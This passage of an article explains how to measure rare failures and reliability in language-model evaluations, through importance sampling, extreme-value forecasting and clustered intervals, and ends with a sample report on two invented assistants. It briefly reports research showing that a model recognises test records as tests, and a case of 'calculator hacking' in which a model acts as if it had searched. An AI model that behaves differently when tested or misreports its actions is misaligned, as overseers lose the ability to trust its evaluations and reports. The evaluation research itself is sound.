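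Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more attempts than estimating an upper bound for it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) consider a model that fails once in 100,000 answers. Estimating that rate with a standard error of one in a million, a tenth of the rate, would take about 10 million attempts.

Repeated attempts at the same questions are a poor substitute for new questions. If a model always fails certain questions and never fails the rest, ten attempts without a failure at each of 30 questions provide no more information than one attempt at each. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 9.5%, instead of the 1% that 300 different questions would give.

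### When false alarms outnumber failures

The bound also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only 80% of them, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), or 1.25% for 300 clean answers.

False alarms do more damage. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.01%, and the grader catches every failure but also flags 1% of good answers. A million answers would give:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
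|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 0 |
| Good answers | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The measured rate is 1.01%, about 100 times the true rate. A perfect model would score 1.00%, so the evaluator could barely tell the two models apart.

To correct for false alarms by subtracting their rate, an evaluator would need to know that rate precisely. Estimating it with a standard error of 0.005 percentage points, half the true failure rate, would require people to check about 4 million good answers. It would take them much less work to recheck a random 1,000 of the 10,099 flagged answers, which would include about ten real failures, enough for a rough estimate. To find out how many failures the grader misses, the evaluator can test it on answers already known to be bad.

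OpenAI has published failure rates low enough that a test set could miss the failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade real ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehavior. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate in the "Fabricated Facts" category was 267.7 per 100,000 responses, or about 0.27%. In other tests, OpenAI found a major factual error in 5.8% of the same model's responses, so the category presumably covers only a small part of what users would call hallucination.

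Most of the rates for prohibited content were much lower, with six of nine categories below 20 per 100,000 and self-harm at 5.0. A measured rate this low is evidence that the grader rarely raises false alarms, since flagging more than 0.005% of good answers would have produced a higher figure. But it doesn't show how many of the five flagged responses were real failures.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

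Importance sampling reduces the number of attempts by making failures more common and then correcting for it:

1. The evaluator makes an altered copy of the model that fails more often.
2. The altered copy answers the question many times, and a grader marks each answer.
3. Each failure gets a weight, which is the probability that the original model would write that exact answer divided by the probability that the altered copy would.
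4. The evaluator adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the total number of answers, including the good ones.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, a good one and a bad one. The original model gives the bad answer with probability 0.001, and the altered copy with probability 0.5. Each failure from the altered copy has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 48 of 100 answers from the altered copy are bad, the estimated failure rate is 48 × 0.002/100 = 0.00096. The estimate is right on average because the weight cancels out the altered copy's 500-fold higher failure rate.

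It is also much more precise. The variance for a single attempt is:

ordinary sampling: 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999

importance sampling: 0.5 × 0.002² − 0.001² = 0.000001

The variance falls about a thousandfold. With 100 answers from the altered copy, the standard error is 0.0001, a tenth of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need nearly 100,000 answers to match it.

Savings on real text are smaller because a model can fail in many ways, and the altered copy has to fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original model invents a citation in 0.05% of answers and a date in another 0.05%. The altered copy invents a citation in half its answers but a date in only one in 100,000. A batch of 1,000 answers would contain about 500 invented citations, each with a weight of 0.001, and almost certainly no invented dates. The estimate would be about 0.05%, half the true rate, and nothing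 in the batch would reveal the error. About one batch in 100 would contain an invented date with a weight of 50, giving an estimate above 5%. These rare overestimates make the method right on average, but a single run would usually underestimate the rate.

Weights also become unstable in long answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if the altered copy makes each token of a 500-token answer 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 145 times as likely. The altered copy therefore has to stay close to the original.

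### Angell and colleagues' estimates

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to small open models. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they blended the token probabilities of the altered copy of the model with the original's, or switched back to the original partway through an answer. They tried many settings on a subset of the questions and chose the one that best matched the original model's failures.

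Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, though the original model would usually not fail at all in a sample that small.

One test measured hallucination on 20 leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. Another measured sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, on 20 more. For both models tested, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer fault. The questions were chosen to provoke these faults, so the rates don't apply to ordinary conversations.

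The reference figures came from 10,000 ordinary answers per question, which is not many for failures this rare. Ten failures in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. One of the main comparisons also left out questions with no failures in the 10,000 answers. A question with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being left out, so the method is tested least on the rarest failures, which are the ones an evaluator would most need it to estimate.

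Angell and colleagues also counted how many of 313 requests that a model should refuse got at least one unsafe answer:

| Model | One answer at temperature 0 | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

When each model gave only a few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B. After about 1,000 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B failed on more. A small test can therefore lead developers to choose the wrong model for a service that will receive the same kind of request thousands of times.

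The last column is pass@10,000 with failures in place of successes, and it is just as sensitive to rare events. A request that gets an unsafe answer once in 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of being counted as a failure. A request that never gets an unsafe answer has the same chance if the grader raises a false alarm once in 10,000 answers. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms were rarer than this. If they were equally likely on every request, they occurred in at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. False alarms could still be more common for models that write differently.

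To calculate the weights, an evaluator needs the probability of every token under both models. Making the altered copy also required access to the original model's internal parameters. Outsiders can do this with open models but not with most commercial ones.

### Sampling more of the questions that cause failures

Kim and colleagues apply the same idea to the questions instead of the model, so they don't need token probabilities. They use school word problems with blanks for names and numbers, which gives roughly 100,000 versions of each problem. The evaluator chooses how often each value appears and can therefore calculate the weights exactly. If a number normally appears in 10% of questions and the evaluator raises this to 50%, each failure on a question with that number gets a weight of 0.2.

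The procedure starts with random questions, finds the values that occur most often in failures, and uses them more often in the next round. After ten rounds, it mixes in some ordinary random questions so that no weight can become very large.

This works when failures are concentrated in a few questions. On one problem, a single value accounted for 86% of a small Qwen model's failures. When a recipe called for one part water, measured in cups, the model unnecessarily converted cups to teaspoons. Two other models had values that caused 81% and 82% of their failures on particular problems. Besides saving attempts, the search gives developers specific errors to fix.

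In most cases, random sampling needed 1 to 17 times as many questions as the method. The largest ratio was 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem. The estimates also distinguished models that would look equally accurate on an ordinary test. On one problem, three models were all more than 99.9% accurate, but their failure rates were 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%.

These are failure rates for a majority vote among 16 answers. Voting removes random errors and leaves the ones a model makes consistently, so the savings are likely to be smaller for single answers. The search also can't improve until it has found a failure.

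For models with no failures in a million draws, Kim and colleagues give a failure rate range of 0% to 0.00053%. The upper end is higher than 3/n because they use a stricter 99% confidence level. But the draws reused a stored set of 16 to 40 answers per question, so they are weaker evidence than a million fresh answers.

### Forecasting from the worst test questions

Importance sampling estimates failure rates for questions the evaluator already has. A deployed model will receive many more questions, and some may be more likely to cause a failure than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from the worst questions in a test to the worst in a much larger set.

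They start from each query's own failure probability, the share of answers to it that would be failures, and define three measures for a set of n queries:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest failure probability of any query.
- *Behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose failure probability is above a chosen threshold.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ).

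Here are two invented models, each with 10,000 queries:

| | Every query fails 0.01% of the time | One query fails 63% of the time, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.01% | 63% |
| Behavior frequency, threshold 50% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |

As with the steady and erratic models, repeated failures on one query are easier to find and fix than failures scattered across many. Aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure, can't separate the two cases, and it also stops being informative at a large scale. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a million queries, aggregate risk is practically 100%, so the expected number of failures, 100, is more useful.

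The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each failure probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For many kinds of data, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

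For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of 0.0001% and the worst in 1,000 has one of 0.01%. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. Continuing the pattern gives:

| Worst query in | −ln p | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
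| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

A small error in the test can greatly change the forecast. If the worst query in 1,000 had a failure probability of 0.02% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 1.7% to 3.9%. Fitting ten points instead of two helps, but ten is still very few.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%.

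The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. For a safety test, an underestimate is the worse mistake. But the errors could be very large, averaging 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

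Forecasts of aggregate risk were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with more than 300 for the simpler method. They are accurate enough for a developer to judge whether to expect a problem once a month or once a century, but not to compare two similar models.

Most of the tests used the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, instead of the probability of any answer that would count as a failure. In 75% of cases in a smaller test with real sampled answers, the method correctly predicted whether any query would have a failure rate above 50%. No test went beyond a thousandfold increase in queries, but a popular service may receive millions of times as many queries as its developer tested.

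Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate the failure probabilities. They reworded 309 requests 25 times each and used 30% of the 7,725 versions to predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one, and a random split puts versions of the same request in both. The experiment also showed that ordinary changes of phrasing can shift a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so the rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rates for others.

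### Models available only through an API

An outside evaluator can usually send prompts to a commercial model and read its responses, but not see its token probabilities. RareTrap, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, works under these conditions. It splits a rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. A fixed procedure turns random numbers into 1,000 prompts, and a program scores how severe each response is.
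2. The evaluator keeps the worst 10%, and the score at the edge of that group becomes a cut-off.
3. Small random changes to those prompts produce new ones, and the evaluator keeps only changes whose responses still reach the cut-off, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. The evaluator repeats this with higher cut-offs until at least 10% of responses reach the target severity, then multiplies the shares together.

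Eshra and colleagues mainly measured how often models responded to a short prompt with at least 20,000 tokens. Such responses waste money and computing time. For a Nemotron model with 9 billion parameters, the longest 10% of responses had at least 637 tokens. The longest 10% of the next group had at least 1,267, and 93% of the group after that reached 20,000. The estimated probability of a response reaching 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.93%.

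For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimate was 0.034% after 3,700 prompts. At that rate, ordinary sampling with 3,700 prompts would find about one such response on average. GPT-5.4's estimate was 1.3%, though it ran at a higher reasoning setting.

Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against ordinary sampling in four cases, and the average of five runs was within the margin of error each time. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons and treat estimates for much rarer events as unvalidated.

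RareTrap hasn't been used to measure hallucination. An evaluator would need a graded score, such as the number of unsupported claims in a response, because the method relies on identifying responses that are close to failing, and a yes-or-no verdict can't distinguish those from other passing responses.

The estimates also depend heavily on how the prompts are made. Each prompt is a string of about 40 tokens, selected with the help of a second language model. Changing that second model lowered the estimate for the Nemotron model from 54.5% to 0.93%. Claude's safety filter also blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Eshra and colleagues say the results can be used to compare models on the same prompts, but not to estimate how often users would see the behavior.

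### Whether test queries resemble real ones

These calculations apply only to the population of queries that the evaluator sampled. Suppose a model answers 30,000 test queries without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.01% on its failure rate. If 1% of real queries are of a kind missing from the test, and the model fails on 5% of those, its real failure rate is at least 0.05%, five times the bound.

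A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

Their alternative is to replay real conversations with an earlier model. They cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next response. Once the new model is in use, they grade its real conversations the same way and compare the rates. This comparison is the most direct check of whether test results carry over to deployment.

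The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 20 kinds of misbehavior and three releases. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

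The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall as replaying conversations. But replaying was more accurate for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, such as how tools responded. With a perfect replay, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because developers can improve the software. But the comparison uses the same grader before and after release, so it can't detect mistakes the grader makes both times.

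Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The public data is a reasonable substitute for evaluating chat, but Williams and colleagues haven't tested it for agents.

Even replaying real conversations can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues calculate that with about 700,000 responses, they could rule out new kinds of misbehavior more common than about 1 in 35,000, assuming their automated search finds anything that appears at least ten times. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskier conversations and reweighting the results,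 as in importance sampling. That still wouldn't reveal failures that depend on a new tool or ability, because the old conversations don't contain any requests to use it.

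## Combining the measures in one report

An evaluation that covers average success, consistency, hallucinations and rare failures needs a wide range of questions and repeated attempts at some of them. Every attempt costs money, so the evaluator has to decide how to split the budget between adding questions and repeating them.

### Dividing the budget

Suppose a model's success probability averages 0.8, with a variance of 0.10 between questions and 0.06 between attempts at the same question. With T attempts at each of n questions:

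variance of the average score = 0.10/n + 0.06/(n × T)

The square root of this is the standard error, which measures how far the score typically falls from its true value.

| Plan | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, once each | 200 | 2.8 points |
| 200 questions, 16 times each | 3,200 | 2.3 points |
| 3,200 questions, once each | 3,200 | 0.7 points |
| 1,600 questions once each, plus 100 others 16 times each | 3,200 | 1.0 points |

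A given budget fixes n × T, so the second term stays the same however the evaluator divides the budget between questions and repeats. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the best way to estimate an average score is to use as many questions as possible. Asking 200 questions 16 times takes 16 times as many runs as asking them once, but lowers the standard error by only half a point. Even unlimited repeats would leave it at 2.2 points.

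Pass^k and failure rates for individual questions require repeated attempts, so the last plan in the table is a compromise. Its 1,600 single attempts are enough to estimate the average with a standard error of 1.0 points, and the repeated attempts at the other 100 questions are used to estimate pass^k and the individual failure rates. With only 100 questions, the standard error of pass^k could be as high as 5 points.

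The usual advice for pass@k is to make at least two to four times k attempts per question. Fang, Liu and colleagues recommend this range in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), and *QuestA* (2025) uses at least 2k. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a question on each attempt, the standard deviation of its estimated pass@5 on that question is 47 points with five attempts, 29 with ten and 19 with twenty. Extra attempts don't make up for a benchmark with few questions. With 128 attempts per question, Fang and colleagues calculate a worst-case margin for pass@32 of 1.4 points on a benchmark of 974 problems and 7.9 points on a benchmark of 30.

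Measures of consistency may need more repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times per question and tracked the share of variance due to differences between questions. The estimate stabilized after 8 to 16 attempts per question when the task was retrieving facts from documents, but took at least 32 on harder reasoning tasks.

Some agents' results hardly vary between runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran a computer-use agent with the Astra model five times on 50 tasks. The agent succeeded every time on 42 tasks and never on six, so its pass@5 of 88.0% was barely above its pass@1 of 87.2%. A trial with a few dozen tasks would have shown that more repeats weren't worth running.

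Using a small trial to decide which individual questions to repeat is riskier. The trial is meant to identify the questions with the most variable results so that they get more attempts, but a model with an 80% chance of success on a question will pass three trial attempts in a row about half the time. The evaluator would then wrongly treat that question as settled. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that this kind of noise can make targeting less precise than dividing attempts equally among the questions.

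Once the evaluator has used every available question, rewording the questions may reduce error more than repeating them word for word. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. After all the questions had been used, averaging over several wordings eventually halved the remaining error.

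Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the number of repeats needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of success varies evenly across questions from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, the model gets the same half of the questions right on every attempt. The variation between attempts disappears, but the variance between questions triples, and more repeats cannot reduce it.

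### Calculating the intervals

The most common mistake with repeated attempts is to treat each one as a different question. For 200 questions asked 16 times each, the formula for 3,200 independent answers gives a standard error of 0.7 points instead of 2.3. Miller warns against this, but Mustahsan and colleagues give that formula a few paragraphs before the correct one.

The remedy is to treat the attempts at each question as one cluster. For pass@1, the evaluator averages the attempts at each question, then divides the standard deviation of those 200 averages by the square root of 200 to get the standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

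Many other measures, such as CVaR, have no equally simple formula, but the evaluator can use a bootstrap, as *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) does:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200, allowing the same question to come up more than once, and keep all the attempts at each.
2. Recalculate the measure on this new set.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

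If no attempt produced a serious failure, none of the 10,000 new sets will contain one, and the interval will run from zero to zero. The evaluator needs the zero-failure bound instead. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also warn that the standard-error method gives poor intervals on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Questions can form clusters too, for instance when several come from one template or one software project. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems, each a variant of some template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. If r is the correlation between results on questions from the same source and m is the number of questions per source, the ordinary interval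 should be wider by a factor of:

√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

With r = 0.74 and m = 10, the factor is about 2.8. One hundred such problems are worth only about 13 unrelated ones.

Without this correction, the 95% intervals for pass@1 contained the true score only about half the time. Resampling whole templates raised this coverage to only 85%, because ten templates are too few to measure how much templates vary. Qiu estimated r from separate data, which raised coverage to 93%. The same correction gave only 76% coverage for pass@16, so intervals for pass@k on clustered questions still need a warning.

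### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of average success. For answers marked right or wrong, the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every question. With c successes in n attempts:

estimated p = (c + 1)/(n + 2)

variance of the estimate = p(1 − p)/(n + 3)

A model that succeeds in all eight of its attempts at a question gets an estimated success rate of 90%, with a margin of error, whereas the ordinary calculation gives 100% with a margin of zero. Averaging the estimates over all questions gives a score and a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true score if the starting assumption is reasonable.

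Hariri and colleagues prove that this score ranks models in the same order as a plain average over the same number of attempts. But the imaginary results pull this score towards 50%. With 16 attempts per question, a plain average of 80% becomes 76.7%, so readers shouldn't compare one kind of score with the other.

One experiment tested how quickly rankings settle by running 11 models 80 times on four mathematics contests. On two of the contests, the ranking by average success settled after about 44 and 27 attempts per question, while the ranking by the best version of pass@k took about 70 and 49. But "settled" meant matching the final ranking by average success, which gives the average an advantage. The experiment is a strong argument against using pass@k to rank models by their typical performance, but not against using it where a checker will choose among several attempts.

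Ranking models with similar scores takes many attempts per question, whichever method is used. In a simulation with 30 questions, it took 199 attempts per question to rank two models with true averages of 60.8% and 62.1% with 95% certainty. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) similarly recommends at least 64 attempts per question on tests of this size.

These figures concern only the questions in the test. For 200 questions asked 16 times, the Bayesian standard error would be about 0.5 points, compared with the 2.3 points calculated above for the wider population of similar questions. The narrower interval is appropriate only for analyzing results on a fixed test, such as checking whether an update changed a model's results on it.

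### A sample report

Here is a one-page report on two coding assistants, Alder and Birch. The assistants and all their results are invented.

| Setting | Both assistants |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 300, each from a different software project |
| Attempts | 10 per task, 3,000 in total; blank outputs count as wrong |
| Temperature and reasoning | 0.7, medium reasoning |
| Tools | Terminal in an isolated environment, no web access |
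| Checker | Hidden tests, which accept about 1% of wrong programs |
| Intervals | 95%, with each task as a cluster |

| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 67% (63–70) | 63% (58–68) |
| pass@5 | 90% (87–93) | 69% (64–74) |
| pass^5 | 37% (32–42) | 56% (51–62) |
| Tasks solved always / sometimes / never | 90 / 190 / 20 | 165 / 45 / 90 |
| Wrong programs, share of all attempts | 31% (28–35) | 17% (13–21) |
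| Abstentions, share of all attempts | 2% (1–3) | 20% (16–24) |
| Hallucination rate: programs that use a nonexistent package, function or parameter, share of attempts containing code | 10% (8–12) | 3% (2–4) |
| Tasks on which at least one attempt deleted data it should have kept | 5 of 300 (0.5%–3.8%) | 0 of 300 (upper bound 1.0%) |

Alder scores higher on pass@1 and much higher on pass@5. Birch is more consistent, writes fewer wrong programs and hallucinates less, partly because it declines to answer a fifth of the time.

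Alder's lead on pass@1 may be due to chance. If the evaluator had treated the 3,000 attempts as independent, the intervals would have been 65% to 68% for Alder and 61% to 65% for Birch, and Alder would have looked clearly better.

Two models may differ even if their intervals overlap. Miller recommends calculating the difference between the models on each task, then finding an interval for the average difference. This removes much of the variation caused by task difficulty. If the correlation between the models' results is 0.5, the interval for Alder's lead is −1 to +8 points, compared with −3 to +10 without pairing. The evaluator would need nearly 1,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of this size.

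The five-to-zero split in cases of deleted data is also weaker evidence than it looks. If both assistants were equally likely to delete data, all five cases would still fall on the same assistant about 6% of the time.

### Choosing between the two assistants

A software team with a thorough test suite might have its system request up to five programs per task, run each one in an isolated environment and keep the first that passes. The team should choose Alder, which would solve about 90% of tasks like these, compared with 69% for Birch. More attempts wouldn't help Birch much because it never solved 90 of the 300 tasks, and its pass@10 is only 70%.

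Alder's higher hallucination rate matters little here, as long as the system installs only approved packages. With a checker that accepts 1% of wrong programs, about 1% of tasks would end with a wrong program that passed. If the team's own tests accepted 10% of wrong programs, about 8% would, and the choice would be less obvious.

Now imagine an office whose staff ask for short scripts to update customer records. They have no tests, can't read code and run whatever they get. For 1,000 requests, the report suggests these results:

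| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 667 | 313 | 20 |
| Birch | 630 | 170 | 200 |

Alder would provide 37 more correct scripts and 143 more wrong ones. Birch is therefore the better choice if the harm from a wrong script is more than about a quarter of the benefit from a correct one, as it surely is when the wrong script corrupts customer records. Birch's higher pass^5 is another advantage if staff make the same request every week.

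Comparing two models can show which is safer, but not whether either is safe enough. Birch is still wrong 17% of the time, so the office should run Birch's scripts on a copy of the records and have someone inspect the result.

### Costs and side effects

Repeated attempts take a lot of compute, especially with agents. The 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.6 billion tokens, or about 2.1 billion for each agent set-up to attempt 500 tasks ten times. One run per task would have used a tenth as much. Estimating r on clustered questions can also take more attempts than it saves. Qiu's preliminary test took 2,560 attempts, but the evaluation it was meant to plan needed only 1,600. Estimating r is worthwhile only if the evaluator reuses the estimate or already has suitable results from earlier models.

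Splitting a budget across several measures makes each one less precise, especially the rates of rare, severe failures. In the sample report, the upper end of Alder's interval for deleted data is seven times the lower end. Omitting such an imprecise figure would hide five cases of deleted data from a buyer who might care about nothing else, though readers may take the figure more seriously than it deserves. Publishing the count and its interval is better than publishing "1.7%" alone.

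More measures also give developers more figures to choose from in their advertising. Alder's developer could truthfully advertise that Alder "solves 90% of tasks" without mentioning that this requires five attempts and a checker. Birch's developer could likewise say that Birch hallucinates less than a third as often as its rival, without mentioning that it declines one request in five. Favorable figures can also arise by chance. Two equally good models compared on seven independent measures have a 30% chance of differing significantly on at least one at the usual 5% level. Evaluators can limit both problems by naming their main measure before they run the test and publishing the whole table afterwards.

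Training a model to improve one measure can make another worse. Fang and colleagues found this in diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of an answer in any order. Filling in the most certain words first improves single answers but makes repeated answers more alike, so extra attempts raise pass@k less. A developer could similarly lower a hallucination rate by making the model decline more questions. A combined report shows such trade-offs, but developers can still train for every measure in it at once, so evaluators should keep some tasks private.

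### One score or separate columns

Buyers eventually have to pick one model, and a table with eight rows doesn't tell them which. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) argues that separate percentages for correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions are often hard to compare, and adds a single F-score. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and a abstentions:

F-score = 2c/(2c + 2i + a)

The best argument for a composite like this is that readers of separate columns combine them anyway, using weights they never state and may change to suit the model they prefer. A published formula applies the same weights to every model, and anyone can check it. The exact weights may not matter when one model is clearly best. Hariri and colleagues scored models under several sets of weights, with different sets stressing correct answers, formatting, brevity or well-judged confidence. The same model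 came first every time, though models in the middle of the table changed places.

Separate columns are useful because no set of weights suits every use. Alder is the right choice for the software team but not for the office, so any single ranking would mislead one of them. Birch has the higher F-score, 70% to Alder's 67%, but that doesn't help a team that loses nothing by discarding wrong programs.

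Composites can also create unintended incentives. Under the F-score, a model raises its expected score by guessing instead of abstaining whenever the guess's chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. This threshold is lower for weaker models. Birch would gain by guessing at anything above 35% confidence, while a model with an F-score of 20% would gain by guessing at anything above 10%. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) found that another composite, meant to balance helpfulness and truthfulness, encouraged hallucination, and proposed a different composite to replace it.

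*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that abstention rates and penalty scores are hard to interpret without each other. It also recommends reporting results separately for different groups of users, since a model may decline medical questions far more often in Swahili than in English.

It is better to publish the columns and the underlying counts and let each buyer calculate a composite for a particular use. The comparison of wrong and correct scripts for the office is such a composite, and the office can choose and defend its weight. A public leaderboard that must have one ranking should state its weights and show whether reasonable changes to them would alter the order.

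### A checklist for reading a report

- Check that every model had the same tools, answer-length limit and value of k, and that the report names the model version, temperature and reasoning setting.
- Find the number of questions and the number of attempts at each. In a pass@k calculation, n must count independent attempts, not the tests that one program passed, a mistake that Jiang and colleagues describe.
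- Find the denominator of every hallucination rate, and read the rate next to accuracy and abstentions.
- Ask how the evaluator recognized an abstention. Moon counted 20% of one model's replies as abstentions under one rule and 1% under another.
- Look for missing outputs. In *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), a Ministral model scored 19.3% when failed outputs counted as zero and 29.8% without them, which moved it from well behind a sister model to slightly ahead.
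- Check what the error bars mean. "± 2 points" could be a standard error, which implies a 95% interval of about ± 4, or it could be the interval itself. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* complains that most error bars have no clear label.
- Check that the intervals treat repeated attempts, and questions from the same source, as clusters.
- Look for evidence of how often the checker accepts bad answers and rejects good ones.
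- See whether the evaluator tried more than one wording. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends reporting how far scores spread across a fixed set of wordings. For agents, look for changes to the task's files and tools too, since Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, found that agents that coped well with rewording often broke down when their surroundings changed.
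- Count the failures behind any tail measure. If there were none, look for an upper bound instead of a zero.
- Note which measures are absent, and whether the intended use depends on one of them.
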